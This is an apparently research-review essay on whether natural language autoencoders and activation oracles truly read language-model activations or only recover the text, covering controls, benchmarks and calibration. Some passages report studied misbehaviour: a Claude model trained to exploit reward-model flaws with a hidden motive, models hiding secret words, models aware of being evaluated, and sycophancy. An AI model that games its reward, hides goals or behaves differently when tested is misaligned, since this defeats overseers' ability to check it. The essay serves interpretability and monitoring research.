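The reconstructor needs descriptions that vary consistently with the activations, but the descriptions don't have to be true. For example, if the verbaliser mentions a book whenever a text is about physical exercise, the reconstructor can learn that "book" means exercise and reconstruct the activation well from a false description.

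*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that comes close to this. The researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way. For another, they told Claude to write bad descriptions for the first stage of training, such as claiming that a baking recipe is about dogs. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts.

| Descriptions in the first stage | FVE after all training | Plausible claims |
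|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately bad guesses | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made hardly any plausible claims. Before reinforcement learning, 21% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible, and afterwards the share was lower. The researchers write "plausible" instead of "true" because they could check the claims only against the text.

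Reconstruction does remove some false statements. In another version, every description in the first stage ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps. That sentence couldn't help the reconstructor because it never changed, whereas a false claim that varies with the text can help. A small amount of true content may also account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Even Claude's bad descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of normal descriptions, which is about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

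Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate. According to the same post, 64% of that NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA's, so FVE is a poor guide to which NLA to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved.

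An earlier result by Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, supports the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But a description can identify an activation without explaining what it represents, and Chalnev concluded only that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

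The reconstructor can help check single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Both checks concern claims about the text the target model had read, which anyone can verify against that text. They may work less well for claims about what the model was planning.

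Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use interventions to test descriptions of plans. After Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. The model then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The steering succeeded only about half the time, but it is good evidence that this part of the description corresponded to something the model used. The description also quoted lines of verse that weren't in the prompt, and the experiment doesn't support those quotations.

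NLAs have also done well at finding planted knowledge. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers during training, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI investigator without access to the training data found this hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools. However, the NLA started as a copy of the investigated model, so the verbaliser had the planted knowledge in its own weights and may have recalled it instead of reading it from the activations.

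A test on Taboo models in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem, because the NLAs came from the original models and had no training on the secrets. Across 12 Taboo models, the NLAs named the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions. Some of these successes could still come from hints in the text, if there were enough to guess the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) experiments with training NLAs to recover concealed knowledge, which brings back the risks of training on planted facts.

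*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes hidden facts from a less artificial source. One of its tests uses English essays by people with nine different native languages. A writer's native language may help a model predict the next word, but a chatbot has probably had no training to mention it. The label comes from a record about the writer, so nobody has to plant the fact, but the target model may have inferred a different native language.

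Evaluation awareness is harder to check, because nobody can observe whether a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the model as aware in a response if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model was aware on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate fell or stayed the same when Claude rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away.

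These results make it likely that the descriptions contain real information about awareness, but individual descriptions may still be unreliable. One description counted as showing awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which could mean only that the model recognised a familiar kind of problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as the model's degree of belief.

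An NLA can't take a question, but it can be a starting point for training a decoder that does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalisers from four stages of NLA training and trained them on Pan and colleagues' questions and answers. All of them did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 trained only on the questions and answers. More reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the version whose NLA training used only Claude's descriptions sometimes did best. Training on context prediction first was often just as good and took less compute. But after two or three million passages of context prediction, the decoders ignored the question in one of the tests and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

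## Can a decoder answer by recovering the text?

A language model working on a problem mentions modular arithmetic and then writes "Wait", which often means it is about to go back over a step. A decoder reads the activation over "Wait" and, when asked what the model is uncertain about, answers "modular arithmetic". The activation may contain signs of doubt about that step, or it may only reflect that the words "modular arithmetic" appeared a moment earlier. In the second case, anyone with the text could have given the same answer.

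This example of text inversion comes from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, in which Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Karvonen and colleagues' decoders on tasks related to AI safety. The decoder doesn't have to write out the text it recovers, so the answer doesn't show whether the decoder used this strategy. Text inversion is an obvious strategy for these decoders because 600,000 of their million training examples reward them for producing nearby words. The answers are often right, but they are of little use to someone who already has the text and could ask an ordinary language model about it.

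### What activations can add to the text

A simple argument from information theory shows when a decoder could do better than a reader of the text. Let x be the text up to a certain token, θ the target model's weights and h the activation over that token. The model computes h from x and θ and nothing else, so anyone who has both can compute h too. Using the conditional mutual information from earlier, this means

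I(answer; h | x, θ) = 0

Someone who has the text but not the weights can still learn something from h, up to a limit:

I(answer; h | x) ≤ I(answer; θ | x)

In words, whatever an activation reveals beyond the text comes from the weights, and so from what the model has learned.

Suppose ten models have each learned a different favourite food for an invented person, Maria Silva, and one of them reads "My name is Maria Silva". The text is the same for every model, so all ten foods remain equally likely given the text alone, an uncertainty of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If the model recalls the food when it reads the name, its activation can supply all 3.3 bits. But someone with that model's weights could compute the activation from the text.

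The argument covers what information is available, but not how much work it takes to interpret. A person with the text and the weights has billions of numbers and no easy way to interpret them, so a decoder could still save a lot of work. The argument also assumes that nobody interferes with the model while it runs. A researcher who adds a vector to the activations puts in something that is in neither the text nor the weights.

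Most decoders start as a copy of the target model, so they have nearly the same weights. Bauer and colleagues point out that such a copy could compute the same activations itself if given the text. A decoder that recovers the text may therefore need nothing else from the activations. But if the target model has had further training that the decoder hasn't, as when it has learned a secret, its activations can contain facts that the decoder can't get any other way. This makes these models the best place to test whether a decoder reads more than text.

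### Recovering the text on purpose

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They found that on questions about attributes such as a country's currency, an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B given only the text did as well as a LatentQA decoder given activations. This result shows only that the text is enough to answer these questions. The activations might not preserve enough of the text for a decoder to use.

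To find out, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a web search dataset, to reconstruct each passage from its layer-15 activations. They used this inverter to reconstruct the attribute-test prompts, which it had not trained on. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructions.

| Question about | LatentQA decoder | Llama with the original text | Llama with the reconstructed text |
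|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| A food's country | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| A product's company | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The last two columns never differ by more than a point, so reconstruction lost almost nothing that mattered for these questions. The decoder could therefore have reached its average score by recovering the text and answering from that, although the experiment can't show that it did. On the two questions about athletes, the decoder scored 7 to 8 points higher than both text-based methods. It may have read something in the activations that the target model had recalled about the athlete, or it may have benefited from the scoring, which required the answer to appear within 20 tokens. LatentQA training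 teaches the decoder to give short answers, while an ordinary Llama may use up its 20 tokens on a preamble.

Text inversion is harder from a single activation. Li and colleagues' better inverter for this case, built on Google's T5-Base, led to correct answers about 30% of the time, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. The 38% counts Patchscopes as correct if pasting into any layer produces the right answer. When Patchscopes had to use a single layer for reading and another for pasting, it averaged about 10%.

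*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses text inversion as its method. An inverter receives one activation, from the last token of a passage of up to 64 tokens, and reconstructs the passage without knowing the question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions from the reconstruction. The paper compares this method with other decoders trained on the same passages, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. It scores answers from 0 to 1 on how well they capture the gist and details of the passage.

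| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.42 |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.48 |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 0.49 |
| Inverter, ordinary training | 0.46 |
| Inverter, after four rounds of preference training | 0.61 |

In each round of preference training, the inverter wrote eight reconstructions of a passage and learned to favour the ones that led to better answers, while the other methods had no such training. Qwen3-32B both helped to pick the better reconstructions and graded the final answers, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. Repetition also made up at least half of the text in 28% of the final reconstructions. Even so, the result suggests that a decoder gains little from knowing the question when the question is about the passage. A person can also check the reconstruction against the original before trusting an answer. But a method that aims to reproduce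 the passage will not report a conclusion that the target model drew from it.

### Facts that only the target model has learned

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA to test decoders on questions that the text can't answer. They invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and trained target models on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The decoder reads activations from a prompt that gives a person's name but not their attributes. PersonaQA has three versions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target model.

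| Version | How names relate to attributes | LatentQA decoder | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Attributes fit the name's likely background | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled | Same attributes, reassigned among the people | 3.5% | 1% |
| Fantasy | Invented names and invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

The decoder could have reached 33% accuracy on the original version by guessing from names. If someone with a Brazilian-sounding name usually comes from Brazil, the decoder only has to recover the name to guess the country. Shuffling the facts makes that strategy useless, and accuracy drops sharply. When the decoder read activations from a model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. That model had never learned the original facts, so the decoder was evidently guessing from the names.

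The zero on the fantasy version is weaker evidence, because a correct answer requires the decoder to write a made-up word it has never seen. It could fail to do that even if it had found the right information in the activation. Li and colleagues therefore trained a decoder on the biographies from a larger fantasy set before giving it the usual LatentQA training. Its average accuracy rose to 24%, about the same as a linear probe's.

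They then gave the same decoder activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned about these people. The decoder still averaged 27%, though it should have failed if it was reading the facts from the activations. Some of this is luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the score was no lower than with the model that had learned the facts, so the decoder was probably recovering the name and recalling the rest from its own training. Anyone building a dataset around planted facts should therefore keep those facts out of the decoder's training text.

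Karvonen and colleagues built their own PersonaQA because the original data wasn't public. It uses shuffled attributes for 100 people, with 500 biographies and interviews for each. The target model reads "My name is" followed by a name, and the decoder answers questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" On the open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained decoder and rose to about 14% with the full training mixture. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference there.

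Fourteen percent is low, but it is probably better than guessing. Many attribute values belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same value would usually be right 3 to 5% of the time, which is about what the untrained decoder scores. Recovering the person's name shouldn't help either, because the facts are shuffled and the decoder never trained on them.

It is also unclear how much better a decoder could have done. The target models answered open questions correctly more than 80% of the time but were near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations may not encode the facts robustly. The prompt may also explain the low scores. Nothing in "My name is Maria Silva" calls for her favourite food, so the target model may retrieve it only when someone asks.

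### Tests on a reasoning model

Jakkli and colleagues looked for tasks that involve an ordinary model and that a decoder can't solve by recovering nearby text. Their target model was Qwen3-32B, and they read activations from halfway through its layers.

In one task, the model had to answer an arithmetic problem without a chain of thought, and the decoder had to predict the answer from the activations just before it. The decoder kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. On the harder problems, the model may not have worked out an answer yet, so the activations may not have contained one. But the decoder also failed on 1 + 1, which this doesn't explain. Jakkli and colleagues note that the right number could still have been among the decoder's next most probable answers, which they didn't check.

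Another task was about sycophancy. They used moral dilemmas for which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed the model's answer, while the model defended the new answer in its chain of thought without mentioning the user. The decoder had to distinguish these responses from ones written without a hint. They measured success by AUC, the share of pairs in which the sycophantic response gets the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5. The decoder scored 0.60 with the activations of the whole response. With only ten prompts of each kind, that could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction.

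A probe scored 0.77 on the same activations, but it was tested on its training data, so its accuracy on new data would probably be lower. The description also suggests that the model always chose answer B with a hint and answer A without one. If so, the probe could have learned to recognise the letter rather than sycophancy. It is therefore uncertain how much information about sycophancy the decoder missed.

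The third task has the best design. The model received either a complete puzzle or one that lacked a key fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. Jakkli and colleagues picked 54 neutral fragments from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the decoder whether the model was missing information.

| Puzzle | Fragment | Decoder reports missing information |
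|---|---|---|
| Complete | Written by the model | 59% |
| Incomplete | Written by the model | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

In the first and third rows, the decoder reads activations over identical words, but the puzzle and reasoning that precede those words differ. The decoder gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases, so the higher rate in the second row may come from the words of the fragments. In the copied fragments, the decoder never named the missing fact. The activations over such bland words may not have contained the difference, or they may have contained it in a form that the decoder couldn't turn into an answer. Bersia and Gaintseva draw this distinction between what an activation represents and what an oracle can verbalise. A probe trained to tell the first row from the third would help decide between these explanations.

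The results for backtracking were mixed. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 points where the model was about to reconsider a step, preferring cases where the text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of the decoder's answers were correct and specific. Removing the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text left about 5%.

They also edited the reasoning before some of these points so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but left the tokens that the decoder read unchanged. In one example, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. It originally used an algebraic identity, and the decoder mentioned algebraic identities. After the edit it checked the last digit, and the decoder mentioned doubts about the digits beyond the last one. The decoder adapted correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it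 was reading. Since those tokens hadn't changed, the decoder must have recovered this earlier text from the activations.

The decoder did better when it could choose from a list. Given four possible reasons for a backtrack, it picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that had only the same tokens as text. However, there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

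The decoder's clearest success came when Jakkli and colleagues steered the model by adding a weak "pirate" vector to its activations. The model's reply barely changed, and a language model that read it noticed nothing, but the decoder described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". The decoder could not have produced that answer by recovering the text, because the pirate concept was never in the text. This is also about the easiest possible case, since a single concept was added directly to the activations. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training a secret into a model may have a similar effect, which would help explain why decoders do well on such models and badly on ordinary ones.

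### Were the tests too harsh?

Bauer and colleagues reply that the near-chance result on sycophancy is largely an artefact of scoring. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an AUC of 0.83 but an accuracy of only 0.50, because of the tendency to answer "No" described earlier.

A small example shows how the two can differ so much. The margin is the decoder's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No".

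| Case | Margins | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | −1, −2, −3 | No, No, No |
| Honest | −2.5, −4, −5 | No, No, No |

Every answer is "No", so accuracy is 50%. But the sycophantic case has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89.

This explanation doesn't fully fit the original result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUC. It could still apply if they calculated AUC from the written answers, because a decoder that always writes "No" gives every case the same score and so has an AUC of 0.5, whatever the margins are. The two groups also used different sets of cases, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The 0.83 does show that a decoder can contain a good deal of information about sycophancy that doesn't appear in its answers, but it doesn't show where that information comes from. Some of it could come from the wording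 of the chain of thought.

There is less disagreement about the general advice. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) also suggests, based on the tests on the released Qwen3 oracles, that multiple choice, yes-or-no questions and probability scores give more signal than free text. The order of fixed answers can bias an oracle's choice, so the test in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses both orders.

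Bauer and colleagues' other objection is that a decoder needs more than a few activations. They asked decoders why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack and graded the explanations from 0 to 5. The original oracle averaged 1.26 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With around 20 activations it matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text, and with 50 it scored higher. So some of the earlier failures probably came from giving the decoder too few activations. But an average of 2.10 is still poor, and having 50 activations also makes it much easier to recover the text. Outscoring ordinary Qwen3-8B doesn't rule this out, because that model wasn't trained to answer such questions.

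### Controls for a dataset

Anyone who wants to know what a set of questions tests can use the same few checks. The checks differ in what they take away from the decoder.

| Control | What the answerer receives | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | The question | The wording or general knowledge is enough |
| Text only | The question and the text | The activations may be unnecessary |
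| Same tokens, different contexts | Activations over identical words | If answers change correctly, the decoder reads more than those words |
| Same text, different weights | Activations from differently trained models | If answers change correctly, the decoder reads more than the text |

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends the first control as a standard check, and a case study on censorship shows why. Qwen3 models have learned about events such as the Tiananmen Square massacre but tend to deny or avoid them. Jakkli and colleagues asked a decoder three times about each of three such topics whether the model was hiding information. The decoder detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. It is a copy of Qwen, so it already had the information Qwen would hide, and training it to answer questions seems to have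 loosened its own censorship. Nine attempts are too few to show that activations made it worse, but the results give no evidence that activations helped.

Before training on a set of questions, a dataset builder can run this control by training a decoder on the questions and labels alone, then discarding the questions it gets right on new examples. Removing the activations from a decoder that was trained with them is quicker but less reliable, because that decoder never had to answer without them and may do badly as a result.

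The result of the text-only control depends on how much text the model gets. In the backtracking test, a language model that received only the tokens under the decoder's activations got 0 of 181 cases right. When it also received the user's prompt, it got 51 right. Including the prompt is fairer, since attention can bring information from the whole context into an activation. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues' masking of the control prompt can't prevent text inversion. The prompt's words may still be recoverable from the activations that remain.

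The text-only model should also have the same training as the decoder. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project. They trained a model on the decoder's task but, instead of activations from a point in the context window, gave it everything up to that point. It performed about as well as the decoder. They describe this in a footnote and say they are too uncertain about it to offer it as strong evidence. One would expect this result from the information argument when the decoder is a copy of its target.

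Bauer and colleagues argue that if the result held on every task, decoders would be no better than a text-only model for monitoring what a model is doing. Decoders could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information and help examine a model that has been trained differently from the decoder.

Keeping only the questions that a text-only model gets wrong can leave a dataset full of questions that nobody could answer, which would teach the decoder to guess. Bauer and colleagues therefore require their question writer to also consider whether the activations could plausibly hold the answer. Li and colleagues suggest a more selective approach, which is to collect inputs to which the target model and the decoder would give different answers. If the activations move the decoder towards the target model's answer, the decoder has probably learned something about that model.

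Bauer and colleagues include the third control in their benchmark as a test called "Not Just Reading Tokens", and their improved decoders made significant gains on it. They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward based partly on whether the decoder's answer changed with the context, which raised some scores and lowered others. The edited arithmetic shows the limit of this control, since an answer can change correctly because the decoder has recovered different text from earlier in the context.

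Changing a model's weights while keeping the text the same can test whether a decoder is only recovering the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes such a test on models that each had one of three secret words ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The prompts contained none of these words and were identical for all three versions of a model. The descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25% of token positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Recovering the text can't explain this difference. The decoders weren't trained on the secrets either, so they must have read the word, or something closely related to it, from the activations.

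Counting how often the decoder gives wrong words is essential to this control. In a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the decoder seemed to do unusually well on a model whose secret word was "book", but "book" also appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other secrets.

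## Why do trained decoders give vague or invented answers?

Activation oracles often give answers that are too vague to check. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Claude Opus judged 49.4% of 77 answers to be vague or generic. Other answers were specific but wrong. For instance, when the target model was counting ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle's answer described a different arrangement problem, about the letters of "BANANA".

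Bauer and colleagues partly blame LatentQA, Pan and colleagues' dataset, which is also in the oracles' training mixture. They say its answers often can't easily be retrieved from the activations, its questions are about details of a prompt instead of the model's own reasoning, and the model that wrote them is out of date.

### What LatentQA's labels reward

The prompts that Pan and colleagues published include sample answers for o1-preview to imitate, so we can roughly test these complaints. One sample instruction tells the assistant to make the user reflect on mortality and how it affects personal priorities. None of its five descriptive answers mentions death. In one, the assistant uses "a calm, guiding approach that invites the user to think more deeply". The others describe gently steering the user towards meaningful topics, broader themes or personal values. These answers would fit an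 instruction about choosing a career just as well.

The prompt forbids o1-preview from writing questions that reveal the instruction. It has no such rule for answers, but these sample answers don't discuss the instruction either.

Other samples are better. For an instruction to express despair only through paradoxes, all five descriptive answers mention both despair and paradoxes. The samples show that o1-preview had vague answers to copy, but not how much of the dataset is vague, because Pan and colleagues gave the exact prompts only in their code and paraphrased just some of them in the paper.

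Even a minority of vague labels can make a decoder answer vaguely. Suppose a dataset has the same question about each of 100 instructions. Thirty instructions have the label "It gently guides the user", and the other 70 each have a different, specific label. Now suppose an activation narrows the instruction down to ten equally likely possibilities, three with the generic label and seven with specific ones. The best decoder gives the generic answer a probability of 30% and each of the seven specific answers 10%. Greedy decoding then produces the generic answer, even though the activation has ruled out 90 of the 100 instructions.

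Invented answers can come from the opposite fault, a label that is too specific for the activations. Training on such labels, like the one about how a proud assistant would discuss past difficulties, teaches the decoder to guess. Pan and colleagues' prompts may make the problem worse by asking for subtle replies. For an instruction to express awe, the sample bad reply calls the universe "awe-inspiring", while the good one describes a seed growing into a tall tree. The good reply is better writing, but it gives the decoder fewer clues to the instruction.

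The complaint about prompt details applies best to the 52% of LatentQA that gives the target model information and asks about it. The questions about goals and personas do concern the model's behaviour, which Pan and colleagues wanted to predict, but many are about how it would behave in imaginary situations, such as being asked about the passage of time, rather than what it is currently computing.

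The weakest complaint about LatentQA is that an older model wrote its answers, because an older model can still write good labels. Bauer and colleagues could have tested whether the model's age matters by having a newer one rewrite the answers, but they report no such test.

### Asking about the next part of the reasoning

Their replacement takes its questions from the target model's chain of thought. Bauer and colleagues call them "questions about unarticulated completions" in the post that accompanies the paper, meaning questions about something the model hasn't written yet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning into a prefix and a suffix, then writes a question and answer about the suffix. It looks for questions that the prefix's activations might answer but its text wouldn't. The decoder receives the question with activations from the prefix and learns to give Sonnet's answer.

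Here is an invented example:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | Eight people meet, and each shakes hands once with every other person. How many handshakes are there? |
| Prefix | "Each person shakes hands with seven others. I can find the total" |
| Suffix | "by adding 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, which gives 28." |
| Question | How will the model find the total? |
| Label | It will add the numbers from 7 down to 1. |

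The prefix alone doesn't show which method comes next. The target model might add the numbers, or it might multiply 8 by 7 and halve the result. If it has already selected addition, the activations on the prefix may contain that plan, and the example teaches the decoder to report it. The label also describes what the target model did, whereas o1-preview had to generate a hypothetical account of how a model would behave.

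But the model may not have settled on a method by the end of the prefix. In that case, the label records a choice the model made later, and the decoder learns to guess, just as it does with LatentQA. Sonnet can only judge from the text whether a question is solvable, and Bauer and colleagues don't measure how often it is right. They also warn that language models aren't very good at writing questions for activation oracles or judging the oracles' answers, and advise people to read their datasets by hand.

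One possible check is to have the target model continue from the same prefix ten times. If it adds in five runs and multiplies in the other five, even a perfect decoder could be right only about half the time. If it adds in all ten, the method is predictable from the prefix, though perhaps also from the text alone, which a text-only model could test. The repeated runs would replace Sonnet's judgment with a measurement, but would take ten more runs per question.

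A question may also be answerable from the whole prefix but not from the activations the decoder receives. According to the post, roughly half or more of the training examples contain only one to three activations. (The percentages it gives add up to 110, so the exact share is unclear.) Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference between this way of choosing activations and the original one, but they also found that a trained decoder hallucinates less as it receives more activations, in a roughly linear relationship. This suggests that the information needed for an answer is often spread over many tokens, so some of the training questions with one to three activations are probably unanswerable.

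### What the new questions improved

Bauer and colleagues measured the effect with AObench, their collection of 11 tests. The tests include naming a secret word, recognising that the model is about to backtrack, and predicting which answer the model would give to an exam question if someone interrupted its reasoning. They adjust the scores for chance, so guessing gives 0. Every decoder trained on 50 million tokens, and the scores for the two changes to the data are averages of three runs.

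| Recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original activation oracle | 0.244 |
| Web text replaced by the target model's reasoning | 0.274 |
| LatentQA replaced by the new questions | 0.310 |
| All changes | 0.435 |

The new questions brought the largest gain of any step, 0.066, compared with 0.030 for the target model's own text. If the two gains added up, they would account for half of the total improvement of 0.191. But they may overlap, because both changes train the decoder on the target model's reasoning.

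The rest of the improvement came from changes that have nothing to do with labels. One was to give the decoder activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one. Another was to double the strength with which the program adds each activation to the placeholder's vector, so that the rule becomes

h′ = h + 2|h| v/|v|

The evidence on whether reading five layers helps is inconsistent. It clearly helps in the paper, but Bauer and colleagues report in the abstract of the workshop version that it lowered the training loss without substantially improving the test results.

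It is also unclear how much of the 0.066 comes from better questions. Several AObench tests use activations from the target model's reasoning, as the new training questions do, so the new decoders were trained on material similar to the tests. This can't be the whole explanation, since most of the individual tests improved, but a comparison using another group's tests would be more convincing.

#### Vagueness and hallucination

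To measure vagueness, a language model judges whether each answer is specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. The score (higher is better) rose from 0.076 with the original recipe to 0.205 with the full one, a large relative gain, but it is still low. In the post, Bauer and colleagues doubt that this test is very useful because they don't trust Claude's judgement of vagueness.

Hallucination seemed to get worse at first with the new questions. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the decoder making more specific claims, which are easier to recognise as false. The numbers below are invented to show how a better decoder can look worse.

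| Out of 100 answers | Old decoder | New decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 90 | 20 |
| Specific and correct | 5 | 56 |
| Specific and wrong | 5 | 24 |

The new decoder gives almost five times as many wrong answers as the old one, but it also gives 11 times as many correct specific answers. Of its specific answers, 70% are correct, compared with 50% for the old decoder. Vagueness and hallucination have to be measured together, because a test that only counts false claims would rank the old decoder higher and would give its best score to a decoder that never gave a specific answer.

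Apart from that first step, the hallucination score rose steadily from 68.8% to 84.6% (here, too, higher is better). Doubling the injection strength alone raised it from 79% to 85%, so a good part of the improvement didn't come from the data. The score also averages four tests, including whether the decoder detects missing information and whether it identifies the numbers in a sum. A decoder that got better at reading numbers would therefore score higher even if it made just as many unsupported claims.

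Bauer and colleagues also tried to reduce both faults after training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The results were unstable, and the decoder often collapsed into giving the same kind of answer every time. They also had trouble getting a language model to tell good answers from bad ones, even with written criteria. They conclude overall that the new recipe makes the oracles only slightly more capable but much more pleasant to use.

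### Could the data teach uncertainty?

If "I can't tell" never appears as a label, training doesn't teach a decoder to give that answer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* therefore proposes training oracles to express uncertainty instead of giving vague or invented answers. The proposal doesn't include a dataset, but there are several ways to build one.

The simplest way to train a decoder to decline is to pair a question with activations from an unrelated text and use "The activations don't show this" as the label. For example, the handshake question could be paired with activations from a recipe. But the decoder could learn to decline just by detecting the wrong topic, and it might still invent a method when the text is about handshakes and the model hasn't chosen one. The ten continuations described above would provide harder cases. When they split evenly between two methods,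 the label could be "It could use either method". Too many labels of this kind would make the decoder decline questions it could have answered.

The decoder could also learn to attach a confidence to each answer. A confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are correct, so that answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. One way to train this is to penalise the decoder by

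(c − y)²

where c is its confidence, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the decoder is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.30 for a confidence of 1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.21 for 0.7. No other value does better than 0.7. But the builder would first have to collect the decoder's answers and grade them, and would have to repeat this as the decoder improved. It would also require questions with known answers, which are scarce.

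Bauer and colleagues suggest using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to choose the questions. An NLA would describe the same activation many times, and a writer would ask only about topics that keep coming up. These questions would at least concern something that a model can repeatedly read from the activation. But an NLA can repeat a false claim, such as naming "book" as the secret word for models that have a different one.

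Repeated sampling can also filter answers after training. Bauer and colleagues kept only the Taboo cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed. Out of 1,000 cases, that filter would keep about 194, of which 183 would be right. Without the filter, single answers would be right in about 466 cases, so the filter raises accuracy but loses roughly six in ten of the correct answers.

Such a filter works best when the answer is a single word. With open questions, vague answers may pass more easily than specific ones, because ten versions of "The model is thinking about how to solve the problem" would count as perfect agreement, while ten attempts to name the exact step might all differ.

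### How well can confidence be measured?

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared agreement with four other measures of confidence in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*. They used four activation oracles, based on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, and 20 versions of each target model, each with a different secret word.

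The target model reads a short prompt such as "Hint me", and the oracle receives the activations of its last ten tokens and a question about the secret word. With 100 prompts and three questions for each of the 20 words, there are 6,000 cases per oracle. The secret word never appears in the text, so the oracle can't succeed by recovering the prompt.

The study measures calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculates

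ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 but 60% of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.3 and 30% are right. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. A decoder could get a low ECE by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, but this wouldn't help anyone tell correct answers from wrong ones. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report the AUC, which is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence.

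The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four oracles. The agreement results use a sampling temperature of 1, which means drawing words according to the oracle's own probabilities.

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
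| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
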